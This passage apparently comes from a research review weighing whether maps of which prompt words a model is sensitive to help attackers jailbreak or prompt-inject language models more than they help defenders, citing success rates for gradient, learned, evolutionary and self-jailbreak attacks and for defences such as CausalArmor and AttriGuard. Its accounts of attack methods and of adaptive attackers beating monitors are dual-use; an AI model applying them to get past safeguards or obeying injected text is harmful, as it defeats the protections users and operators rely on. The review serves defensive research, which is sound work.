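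Lin, Niu and colleagues could only reuse finished prompts when they lacked access to the target's weights. Prompts that had worked on Qwen3-8B succeeded 64% of the time on o4-mini and 71.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, both closed models from 2025. The best competing attack reached 50% and 52%, respectively. The prompts transfer, but we can't infer from these rates whether the models' sensitivity maps are alike.

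### Why a map might transfer

Most developers train their models to refuse similar requests, so different models might react to the same words. Chen and colleagues looked for this agreement before they built TriageFuzz. For each model, they trained a simple classifier on its internal values to tell prompts that provoke refusals from harmless ones. They used the classifier's output to measure the model's tendency to refuse, ranked a separate set of prompts by that measure, and compared the rankings between models. The rank correlations were often close to 0.9 for values from an intermediate layer. They averaged about 0.60 for the first layer and 0.85 for the last.

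Correlations this high are less impressive than they sound, because the test set mixes harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, and both models rank every harmful prompt above every harmless one. If $w$ is the rank correlation within each half, the overall rank correlation is approximately

$$\rho = \frac{3}{4} + \frac{w}{4}.$$

Two models that agree only on which prompts are harmful, and whose rankings within each half are unrelated, would still have a correlation of 0.75. An overall correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a within-half correlation of $w = 0.6$, which is substantial but well below 0.9.

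These rankings also compare complete prompts. Two models could agree perfectly on which requests to refuse while depending on different words in them. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) has the same limitation for our purposes. Its hypothesis is that jailbreaks are more likely to transfer between models that represent inputs in similar ways. To measure similarity, the researchers find the $k$ prompts that each model places nearest to a given prompt and compare the two sets:

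$$\frac{|N_A(x) \cap N_B(x)|}{|N_A(x) \cup N_B(x)|},$$

where $N_A(x)$ and $N_B(x)$ are the neighbours of prompt $x$ in models $A$ and $B$. If each model has ten neighbours and they share five, the value is 5/15, or one third. A high value means that the models group prompts in the same way, which makes shared weaknesses more plausible. It doesn't show that they respond to the same words within a prompt.

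*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the importance of each word in a prompt by removing it and recording how much the model's assessment of the writer's intent changed. In one five-word harmful request, the two words that state the harmful act accounted for 58% of the total importance in both the 7-billion- and the 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, although the smaller model gave more weight to one and the larger model to the other. In a version of the smaller model without safety training, all five words had nearly equal importance. So safety training seems to have made both models sensitive to the same two words, which any reader would have picked.

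The two models no longer agreed when the researchers added a suffix from GCG, the gradient-guided attack, optimised on the smaller model. The suffix accounted for 63% of the importance in the smaller model but 35% in the larger one, even though both belong to the same family. The share for text written by a rewriting model fell similarly, from 67% to 43%. Lin, Li and colleagues think such additions depend on details of the model the attacker optimised them for.

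This may help explain why the injections that Hofer and colleagues found with GCG rarely worked outside the Qwen family, and why the choice of surrogate mattered so little for TriageFuzz, which rewrites ordinary language. Sensitivity maps seem to transfer best for plain requests, where an attacker needs them least. When a prompt contains unusual text tuned to one model, a surrogate may poorly predict what another model responds to. The target's self-knowledge could help in those cases, if it extends to such inputs.

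Lin, Li and colleagues used their findings to design an attack that replaces unimportant words in a request until no word stands out as important. The attack can measure importance with BERT-Large, a model that predates today's chatbots and has had no safety training. On GPT-4, it avoided the usual refusal phrases 97.7% of the time, but the success rate was 63.6% when a second model also had to judge the answer harmful. Wang and colleagues tried the attack on six open models and counted only answers with the highest harmfulness score. Their success rates were between 5.5% and 36.5%. Knowing which words matter to a model may therefore be much less useful for getting the answer an attacker wants than for avoiding a refusal.

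Rauba and colleagues' earlier comparison of word rankings suggests that transfer is weaker in general, with correlations between models of at most 0.44. Their prompts and outputs were not limited to refusals, though, and safety training may make models agree more on refusals than on other outputs. Researchers could settle this by using ablation to measure token maps for the same refused prompts on several models, then running the same attack on one target with its own map and with each of the other models' maps. All six open models in the TriageFuzz experiments would be suitable targets.

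### Errors in the maps

Attribution tools make mistakes that could limit the savings further. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven popular methods by hiding a relevant passage in a long, otherwise irrelevant text. All seven gave noticeable importance to the irrelevant text, and the error grew as the input got longer. The paper's new method was 10% to 30% more accurate and remained usable on prompts of up to 10,000 tokens.

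How much such errors slow an attacker depends on what method the attacker would otherwise use. In the invented example, 4 of 40 tokens are decisive, and an edit to one of them works 5% of the time. Suppose a faulty tool gives each irrelevant token one-twentieth of a decisive token's score, and the attacker picks tokens with probability proportional to their scores.

| Prompt length | Chance of picking a decisive token with the faulty map | Queries with the faulty map | Queries with random picks |
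|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 69% | 29 | 200 |
| 400 tokens, 4 of them decisive | 17% | 119 | 2,000 |

The longer prompt makes the faulty map much less accurate, but it reduces the accuracy of random picks even more, so the map saves a larger share of the queries. However, an attacker who can recognise the irrelevant text by reading can ignore it before making a map. Long prompts therefore give little reason to expect a faulty map to save a large share of the queries, unless the important material is hard to recognise.

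Lin, Li and colleagues measured importance by removing words, but the other three attribution-guided jailbreaks rely on attention weights, which are among the less dependable measures of importance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' more accurate attention-based method worked about as well when trained on general instructions as when trained on the target task. An attacker might therefore be able to use such a tool without training it on refused prompts. However, the method was tested on summaries, factual questions, reasoning and opinions, not on refusals.

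Chen and colleagues took their map from a single attention head rather than a simple average. They switched off the surrogate's heads one at a time and chose the one that most affected how the model represented harmful prompts. This shows that the head affects how the surrogate handles such prompts, but not that removing the tokens it attends to would end a refusal. Deleting the highest-scoring tokens and comparing the effect with that of deleting others would test this. Adding known amounts of error to the same map would then show whether accuracy reduces the number of queries needed, or whether the rewriting model does just as well with a rough map.

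## Comparisons with attackers who use no sensitivity information

Attackers already succeed against language models without knowing which words the models are sensitive to. A sensitivity tool adds risk only if it makes new attacks possible or lets people carry out existing ones with fewer queries, less computation or less skill. The savings reported for TriageFuzz, for example, matter only to an attacker who has no easier way to get the same answers.

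### Attacks on twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, often from tests against a fixed list of known attacks or an automated attack with a small budget.

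They used four kinds of attack. The first uses gradients. The second uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write effective prompts. The third is an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the best prompts found so far. In the fourth, people competed online to break the defences. Only the gradient attack calculates anything like input sensitivity. The others involve trying a prompt and using the result to improve it.

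Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time and gradient attacks 96% against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised instruction to the prompt. Nasr and colleagues still call current gradient attacks unreliable and recommend attacks that work directly on text. Their view fits the earlier experiments in which random candidates did about as well as gradient-ranked ones, but it is a judgement from experience. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, so their results don't rank the four kinds of attack.

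The results also don't show how many resources the attacks need. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so they assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. A sensitivity map can't do much to raise a success rate that is already above 90%, but it could still reduce the number of queries. Attackers also got past separate monitors, and knowing how a monitor worked made this easier.

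He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, repeated the exercise for prompt injection, using only attacks that observe what the target does. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack on each of seven defences had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful attack that adapted to the defence. Part of the rise may come from the choice of test cases, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 drawn from the more vulnerable cases. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time against their new defence, so attackers without sensitivity information don't always succeed.

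### Learning from success and failure

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, trained a language model with only 1.5 billion parameters to write prompt injections against AI agents. For each combination of user task and attacker's goal, the model had 260 tries. It wrote a group of candidates, received a reward $R_i$ for each, and compared each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

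Training then made the wording of candidates with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the wording of the others less likely.

An example shows how this can identify the wording that matters. Suppose that, in a group of eight candidates, two succeed, with a reward of 1, and six fail, with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. A phrase in both successes and no failures has a total score of 3.46, so the attacker uses it more often. A phrase in one success and three failures has a total of 0 because the scores cancel.

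Over many groups, the attacker keeps the phrases that the target responds to, without calculating a score for each word of a prompt. Every query is also a serious attempt at the attack, which is less true of queries that only delete a token. This is an inference from how the training works. Researchers could test it by removing parts of the learned text and checking whether the phrases the attacker kept matter most.

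If all eight candidates fail, their rewards are equal and the attacker learns nothing. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr therefore added a second signal by having another model, GPT-4o mini, estimate the chance that each candidate was better than the best one so far. The table compares the resulting attack with others.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-5-nano, banking tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction alone | 11.2% | 6.7% | – |
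| GCG, guided by gradients | 23.0% | 20.2% | – |
| Random changes, judged by GPT-4o mini | 30.0% | 26.3% | – |
| Evolutionary search | 40.0% | 35.0% | 13.9% |
| Learned attacker | 42.5% | 35.0% | 36.57% |

On the banking tasks, the learned attacker and the evolutionary search used the same generating model, the same judge and the same number of queries. The search was a reconstruction of the one used by Nasr and colleagues, who had not released their code, so the original might do better. The two attacks performed almost equally on the small open models, so the large gap between them appeared on only one target, the harder GPT-5-nano. The GCG figures come from earlier work by Hofer and colleagues.

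Chen, Zhang and Tramèr also tested the attack without learning, without the judge's comparisons, and without either. On GPT-5-nano, it succeeded 17.4% of the time with neither, 19.4% with comparisons alone, 25.0% with learning alone and 36.6% with both. On GPT-4.1-nano, an easier target, it succeeded 90.5% of the time with neither and 97.7% with both, so a sensitivity map would have had little room to improve the attack there either.

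The reward partly depended on whether the agent also completed the user's task, which real attackers usually can't see. They could train against a model they control and reuse the text elsewhere, but the results varied widely. In one test, injections learned on GPT-5-nano succeeded 45% of the time on GPT-4o mini and less than 3% of the time on two Gemini models. With a different mix of tasks, the success rate on one of those Gemini models was 55.8%.

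Learning from the target's replies also helps with jailbreaks. *Red-TTT* (2026) describes an attacker that updates its weights while it works on a single goal, using only those replies. With 120 samples per goal, it succeeded 72.4% of the time on average, compared with 55.9% for an attacker that draws samples without learning from them. This comparison counts samples from the attacker but not the extra computation for training it.

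### More attempts and better writers

An attacker can also use a best-of-N attack, which sends many variations of a prompt until one works. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that a budget of roughly 10,000 attempts per prompt was enough to break most of the prompts in its dataset on open models of intermediate size. On the attacker's own hardware, this takes only computation. At 5 cents per query, as in the invented example, 10,000 queries would cost $500, so a sensitivity map that cut the number sixfold would save more than $400 per prompt. The map would be less useful if a better writer could find a working prompt in 25 attempts.

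Language models can also write attacks without sensitivity information. In the automated attack PAIR, one model rewrites a prompt after seeing the target's reply. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes older results in which PAIR succeeded on 88% of goals against one open model, while GCG succeeded on 56% with 256,000 queries. Against another open model, PAIR succeeded on 4% and GCG on 2%.

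In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR, an attack of this kind, with judges of different ability scoring the target's replies. A more capable judge was better at picking out the most promising prompt. But changing the judge made almost no difference when a goal counted as achieved if any of 25 prompts worked. For an attacker who can try all 25, a better signal of progress would therefore save queries without achieving more goals.

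White-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, still seems to help in some cases. Panfilov and colleagues say that language-model attackers are typically less effective than automated white-box attacks. Scale AI found that white-box attacks did better than its own language-model attackers against strongly defended models. But white-box access also lets an attacker score any number of candidate prompts exactly, so neither statement shows that sensitivity information was responsible.

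### Knowing the target's identity

An attacker that knows which model it faces might exploit weaknesses it has learned about. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite harmful requests from a standard benchmark. They told the attacker the target's name in some cases but not in others. Overall, knowing the name did not significantly change the number of successful jailbreaks. The researchers suggest that the targets' safety training was too strong for an effect to show.

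The same models could use another model's name in other tasks. When one model explained a maths problem to another, weaker solvers' accuracy rose by up to 10% if the explainer knew the solver's name. Models that were better at pleasing a judge whose name they knew also tended to gain more from knowing a jailbreak target's name (correlation 0.394). This is weak evidence, because a correlation of this size can easily arise by chance with only nine models.

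A model's name is useful only if the attacker knows something about that model. In a separate test, Choi and colleagues asked models to identify which model family had written a text. The models were right 33.8% of the time when the model that wrote the text was released before their training cutoff, and 14.9% when it was released later. An attacker probably knows little about the newest models from training alone. A self-report would avoid this problem because the information comes from the target.

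### Models that attack themselves

If models know what they are sensitive to, each should be unusually good at attacking itself. *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts* (2023) proposed that a model understands its own safety training better than that of other models. Its attack succeeded about 39% of the time within two rounds, but that figure alone doesn't show whether another model would have done worse.

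Ramesh, Dou and Xu (2024), in *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation*, used one model as both attacker and target. The model explained its refusals and revised the prompt until it stopped refusing. Prompts that GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had written for themselves succeeded 98% and 92% of the time, but 78% and 76% when each model's prompts were used on the other. This gap may not reflect self-knowledge, because each model's prompts had been revised using its own refusals as feedback and would probably fit it best whoever had written them. A fair test would have both models write prompts for the same target with the same feedback.

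Perel (2025) came closer to such a test in *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models*. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini each wrote prompts to attack itself and the other, following nearly identical instructions. Self-written and cross-written prompts each succeeded in 57 of 160 trials (35.6%). Self-written prompts did better with role-play and misleading context, which Perel takes as a sign that a model is most familiar with its own language. But each technique had only 40 trials per prompt source, so moderate differences could be due to chance. The equal overall rates also don't rule out a true difference of 10 percentage points in either direction.

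Differences in ability between attackers can easily hide an effect of self-knowledge. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, after removing the attackers' safety training so that they wouldn't refuse to take part. They measured ability by the scores $a$ and $t$ of the attacker and target on a broad exam, MMLU-Pro. Their typical trend for the success rate $q$ was

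$$\operatorname{logit}(q) = 1.73\,\big(\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)\big)-0.79,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\log\frac{x}{1-x}$. An attacker as capable as its target would succeed on about 31% of goals. One that scored 62% against a target that scored 85% would succeed on about 5%. If models have useful knowledge of their own weaknesses, they should beat the 31% when they attack copies of themselves, and by more than equally capable models from other families do.

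Other studies suggest that general skill matters more. Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, found it much more feasible for recent models to attack copies of themselves than for older ones such as GPT-4o. Yet the best attacker against Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 was OpenAI's o3, which succeeded 60.5% of the time. *SoK* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, reports that prompts from several attacks worked better on a new target than on the model used to construct them. The likely reason is that the original model was more capable or better defended. If so, how easy a target is to attack can matter more than whether the prompt was made for it.

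### Asking the target which attempt is better

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested self-knowledge more directly in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*. Their search changes part of an added text at random, prompts the target model to pick the version closer to the attacker's goal, and keeps that one. The model's answers don't identify which words matter, so in the cost model they help the attacker decide whether to keep an edit but not where to make one.

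The table gives success rates for 56 prompt-injection cases. The middle column shows the results of a search that used the target's log-probabilities, which the Claude models don't provide.

| Target | Before the search | Search with log-probabilities | Search with the target's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
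| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | – | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | – | 62.5% |

This is probably the best evidence that a model's self-knowledge can help attackers. The comparisons worked about as well as log-probabilities, so an attacker who sees only text may be able to use them when the provider withholds log-probabilities. But the first column shows success before any search, so some of the improvement may come from making many more attempts. The missing control is the same search with random answers, or another model's answers, in place of the target's. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr used GPT-4o mini to make comparisons about other targets, and that helped too, so a useful comparison doesn't have to come from the target.

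Zhang, Ding and colleagues checked the accuracy of the comparisons on images, using an open Qwen model with 72 billion parameters whose probabilities they could read. On average, the model's answers matched the real changes in its probabilities, and when it wrongly preferred the new image, the difference was small. Asking the same model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100 was useless, because it nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95. So a model can compare two inputs well even if it is poor at scoring one. The earlier tests of self-knowledge mostly measured predictions about single inputs, so they may understate what an attacker can learn.

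The researchers warn that better models are easier to attack this way. In the image tests, success rose from 5.3% on the smallest Qwen model, which always chose the first option, to 47.4% on the largest. The Claude models didn't follow this pattern: the attack succeeded 45.6% of the time on Haiku 3.5 but 26.3% on the more capable Opus 4. A model can also refuse to compare prompts, as GPT-4o mini consistently did in some jailbreak attempts, which left the search with no feedback to guide it.

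### Competitions and real attacks

More than 500 people took part in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the participants together succeeded on all of them, while the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against one program. But the participants succeeded with limited information about the target and limited feedback from it, so they didn't need a sensitivity tool. They produced 265 successful attacks on one defence that relies on the wording of the prompt and 178 on another.

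Experienced human attackers also do well compared with language models. In tests against GPT-4o, Scale AI reported success rates of 98% for human red-teamers and 91% to 93% for its two best language-model attackers at the time. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr write that the strongest prompt-injection methods still rely on human red-teamers and hand-written prompts. A skilled red-teamer presumably has a good sense of which wording matters, so an accurate map of input sensitivity might help an expert less than a beginner. A competition could test this by giving the map to a random half of the participants.

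Competitions are an imperfect guide to how criminals behave, because organisers decide which models people attack, what they can see and how long they have. Ramesh and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues titled "Real attackers don't compute gradients", but none of the experiments above shows whether criminals use gradients or attribution. There may have been few cases to learn from. Panfilov and colleagues described the real-world harm from jailbroken models as "rather limited", though they relied on sources from 2023 and 2024.

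If incident reports never mentioned these methods, that would be only weak evidence that attackers don't use them. Investigators usually see the prompts an attacker sent, but not the work done on the attacker's computer. GCG often leaves strings of odd tokens that an investigator might recognise, but a phrase that a language model rewrote using a sensitivity map can look like any other sentence. Companies may also leave out technical details to avoid helping imitators, and they can't report attacks they never noticed.

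Suppose attackers use attribution in 10% of incidents, and a report would reveal this in 5% of those cases. There would then be about a 90% chance that none of twenty reports mentioned attribution. Someone who initially thought a 10% rate and a rate of zero were equally likely would still give the 10% rate about a 47% chance after reading twenty reports that don't mention it. The lack of mentions is also weak evidence about future attacks, since attackers have no reason to adopt a more complicated method while simple ones still work.

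## Defence, monitoring and the effects of training self-knowledge

An attacker who has found the decisive tokens still needs a replacement that works, whereas a defender can often delete them or block the action they caused. Sensitivity maps may therefore be more useful for defence than for attack, and several groups have built defences on them.

### Comparing the user's words with outside text

If a user asks an agent to summarise some emails, the agent's actions should depend on that request and not on a sentence in one of the emails. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, turned this idea into a test for prompt injection. When the agent proposes an action that could do damage, such as sending a message, their defence removes the user's request and each piece of outside text in turn, and measures how much less likely the action becomes. The influence of a part $X$ of the context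 $C$ on the proposed action $Y$ is

$$\bar{\Delta}_X = \frac{\log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)}{|Y|},$$

where $|Y|$ is the length of the action in tokens. Suppose a 20-token action has a log-probability of −4 in full context, −5 without the user's request and −24 without a certain email. The request then has an influence of 0.05 and the email 1.0. Because the email has more influence than the request, a second model removes any instructions from it. The defence also erases the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the email, and the agent chooses again.

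Most commercial services don't return the probabilities this test requires, so Kim and colleagues calculate them with a smaller open model. Small models with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks on a Gemini 3 Pro agent, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all. The table shows results for an online-shop agent when the attacker could read the conversation and adapt the injected text to it.

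| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed | Relative time on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 73.6% | 1.00 |
| Repeating the user's request | 72.7% | 65.0% | 1.06 |
| Trained detector | 5.6% | 55.1% | 1.16 |
| CausalArmor | 3.7% | 71.0% | 1.38 |

The trained detector stopped almost as many attacks, but the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks fell by 18 percentage points because the detector often blocked text the agent needed. CausalArmor lowered it by less than 3 points. Its false alarms probably also do less damage, since it is designed to remove only the instructions and keep the facts.

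Kim and colleagues also prove that the chance of a harmful action is at most

$$T \cdot |\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}| \cdot e^{-(\beta+\gamma)},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $|\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}|$ the number of harmful actions available. In log-probability, $\beta$ is how strongly the agent prefers the right action without any outside text, and $\gamma$ is how much the cleaned text adds to that preference. With 10 steps and 5 harmful actions, the bound is 1.7% if $\beta+\gamma = 8$ but 92% if it is 4. The proof assumes that the cleaning works, so it can't show that the defence will hold against an attack that survives the cleaning.

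*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that doesn't need probabilities. It reruns the agent with the same history, but with the outside text rewritten to keep its facts and weaken anything that works as an instruction. The agent may take a proposed action only if the second run produces an equivalent one. Against four kinds of fixed injection, this lowered the average attack success rate from 16.9% to zero on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15.5% to zero on Llama 3.3 70B. The tests left out attacks that change only what the agent writes, and cases where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said.

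The defence roughly tripled the running time, from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds on Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 on Llama. The share of harmless tasks completed rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini and fell from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama. With only 92 tasks, much of either change could be chance. False alarms were clearest in travel tasks, which can take up to 18 actions. Llama's success on them fell by about 20% because its actions varied between the two runs even without an attack, and the defence blocked some legitimate ones.

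Defenders should also compare these methods with one that uses no attribution, such as PromptArmor, in which a language model removes injected instructions from all outside text. In tests by He and colleagues, attacks on PromptArmor succeeded 0.5% of the time on Gemini and 1.1% on Llama, on average, and the defence took 21.1 and 17.7 seconds respectively. Attribution therefore added little protection against fixed attacks for the extra time it took. Attribution seems to have helped more against attackers who knew the defence and could optimise against it. Such attackers succeeded 6.6% of the time against AttriGuard on Gemini, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences that had done well on fixed attacks.

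### Suppressing part of an image

Attackers can also hide an injection in an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of such images matter to the attack. A model that reads images converts them into tokens, much as it does text. When the researchers blanked out a short run of these tokens, the attack was unaffected at most positions but mostly stopped working at a few.

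Their defence finds the important tokens with a gradient. Let $\mathbf{h}_1$ be the values in the model's last hidden layer just before it picks the first output token. Each image token with embedding $e_j$ gets the score

$$s_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert \mathbf{h}_1 \rVert_2 \big\rVert_2,$$

which is how fast the overall size of $\mathbf{h}_1$ changes as the embedding changes. The defence blanks out the top 5% of image tokens and lets the model answer. Gradients were a poor guide to which token swaps would help an attacker, but here they only have to put the important tokens somewhere in the top 5%.

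| Attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Injection, Qwen2-VL | 90.5% | 0% |
| Injection, Phi-3-Vision | 99.1% | 1.6% |
| Injection, LLaVA-v1.5 | 99.6% | 1.3% |
| Image jailbreaks, four sizes of change | 68.2% to 97.3% | 0% to 0.9% |
| Three jailbreaks that alter both image and text | 30.9%, 98.2%, 99.1% | 20.9%, 24.6%, 10.0% |

The defence was less effective when the attack also used the text, which the defence does not change. It added very little overhead, raising answer time from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds and memory use from 15.7 to 17.0 GiB.

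According to the main text, the defence causes virtually no loss of ability, but in the appendix, scores fall from 62.3 to 56.8 on a general test of image understanding and from 67.6% to 61.8% on a test with very small objects. Some loss is expected because the defence blanks out 5% of the tokens in every image, harmless or not. A defender could probably avoid most of this loss by applying the defence only to images that look suspicious, but would then miss some attacks.

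More accurate attribution seems to help this defence. Zhang and colleagues compared their score with a more common one, the gradient of the first output token's probability, on two jailbreaks that succeeded 71.5% and 97.7% of the time without a defence. Blanking out the tokens chosen with the common score lowered these rates to 13.1% and 31.5%. Using their score instead lowered them to 7.9% and 20.2%.

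### One signal for attack and defence

Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Feint and Attack*, used the same attention measurements to build both a jailbreak and a defence. They noticed that more successful jailbreaks tended to draw the model's attention away from sensitive words. Their attack has a language model rewrite a request, then uses attention scores to choose among the versions. It succeeded 94.7% of the time on one benchmark, averaged over five models from 2023 and 2024, compared with 79.1% for the best other attack.

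Pu and colleagues didn't test the attack with random choices in place of the attention scores, so it is hard to say how much the scores contributed. They did find that the attack never succeeded without the rewriting stage, and that it succeeded 41% to 59% of the time without repeated attempts.

The defence calculates a risk score from how widely the model spreads its attention over the prompt. If the score is too high, the defence adds a warning to the model to check for harmful content before answering. On Llama 3 8B, the average success rate of nine attacks fell from 42.0% to 1.0%, and the success rate of the researchers' own attack fell from 92.8% to 1.8%.

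Most of this reduction may come from the warning. Self-Reminder, an older defence that reminds the model to behave responsibly and uses no attention scores, lowered the same two rates to 1.4% and 3.2%. The attention score could still be useful if it kept warnings off harmless prompts, but Pu and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate or the compute needed to run the defence.

### Cheaper detectors and false alarms

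Some detectors use almost no extra computation. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes one that adds a short instruction to the prompt and measures the model's confidence in its first output token, which tends to be lower for jailbreaks. This doesn't show which part of the prompt is responsible, so it is not attribution. Against one group of hand-written jailbreaks, the detector's AUC (the chance that it rates a randomly chosen jailbreak as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt) ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 across six older open models. GradSafe, a gradient-based detector, scored lower on all six, from 0.74 to 0.96.

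A detector with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms, because most prompts are harmless. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts, and one prompt in a thousand is an attack. In a million prompts, it would flag 950 attacks and 49,950 harmless prompts, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. Refusing every flagged prompt would annoy many users. Attribution could make a flag less disruptive, because the defender could remove one passage and still answer the request.

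### Who gains more

Defenders have several advantages over attackers in using sensitivity information. They see the whole input, including text that the author of an injection can't see, and they know what action the agent is about to take. The model's developer also has the weights, so computing gradients and attention takes little extra computation. A company that builds on someone else's closed model doesn't have the weights, but CausalArmor and AttriGuard show that it can still estimate sensitivity with a small open model or by running the agent twice.

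The effects measured so far are also larger for defence. When Wang and colleagues replaced an attacker's attention map with random positions, the success rate fell by only 2.9 percentage points, while the defences above reduce it by tens of points. These comparisons aren't equivalent, though, because most of the defence results compare a complete defence with none, and PromptArmor and Self-Reminder did almost as well without attribution.

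The attacker's main advantage is that one success can be enough. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) describes the contest as asymmetric because a defender has to block many strategies, while an attacker has to find only one prompt. In the online-shop test, CausalArmor would raise the average number of tries per success from 1.1 to 27 if the tries were independent, but this may not deter an attacker who can send 27 messages unnoticed.

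Protection also adds time to every harmless request. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, CausalArmor's 38% increase in time adds as much time per attack as 3,800 undefended requests would take.

Attackers can also adapt once they know how a defence works. Jailbreaks made without knowledge of the image defence succeeded 0.9% and 0% of the time at two sizes of change. Jailbreaks made with that knowledge succeeded 19.1% and 31.8% of the time, still well below the 82.7% and 68.2% without a defence. However, each attack had only 1,000 optimisation steps, so an attacker who ran more might succeed more often.

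Defenders can save work by sharing results between models. Helm and colleagues sent the same prompts to 82 models and mapped them so that models with similar answers were close together. The best defence from a nearby model worked 4.1% better than one from a model by the same provider, and defences developed on three models covered the whole group.

Fifty attack prompts, instead of 2,622, were also enough to predict well which models were in the most vulnerable quarter. The predictions scored 0.94, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.25. With 50 prompts, though, the prediction relied mostly on counting how many succeeded. Similarity to other models helped most with five prompts or fewer. Since the method needs only the models' answers, an attacker could also use it to look for a weak target.

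The defender's advantage is probably greatest for prompt injection, where user and attacker write different parts of the input. If outside text controls an action, the defender can remove that text and still do what the user wanted. In a jailbreak, the user writes the whole input, so it isn't suspicious that the user's words determine the answer. An attacker using injection also usually gets less feedback than a jailbreaker, who can read each answer and try again.

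### Training models to recognise forced answers

Developers could also try to defend models by training them to notice when an attack has affected them. He et al. chose not to ask their agent to explain its own actions, because an agent under an attacker's control can make up a justification. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) tests how well models recognise an attack called a prefill, and whether training helps. In a prefill, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there.

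After each answer, they asked the model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" A model that recognises the attack should claim its ordinary answers and disown the forced ones. The recognition gap measures this:

$$\Delta = P(\text{claims the answer} \mid \text{ordinary}) - P(\text{claims the answer} \mid \text{forced}).$$

A model that claims 80% of its ordinary answers and 20% of its forced ones has a gap of 60 percentage points. The gap is zero if the model claims every answer.

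Before training, ten open models claimed an average of 25.3% of forced answers on prompts where the attack had changed whether the model refused. Qwen3-14B, which had the largest gap, still claimed 12.7%. The models seemed to detect harmful content more than the forcing itself. When Nguyen and colleagues forced a harmless opening instead, the gap almost disappeared in two Qwen models but remained in the Gemma models. Removing an internal direction associated with refusal brought the gap close to zero in all six models they tried. Removing random directions also narrowed the gap in most of the models where they tried it, so refusal probably doesn't fully explain it.

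They then trained nine of the models with three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used correct replies that each model had written itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, rewarded correct replies. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) used pairs of correct and incorrect replies. The training prompts came from three safety benchmarks, and the 584 test prompts came from a fourth. The table gives recognition gaps in percentage points.

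| Model | Before | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.7 | 1.9 | 43.7 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.5 | 14.9 | 2.1 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −12.0 | −2.6 | −9.9 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.7 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.8 | 29.1 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.7 | 18.3 | 25.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.9 | 63.0 | 70.5 | 66.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.6 | 11.5 | 17.1 | 27.6 |
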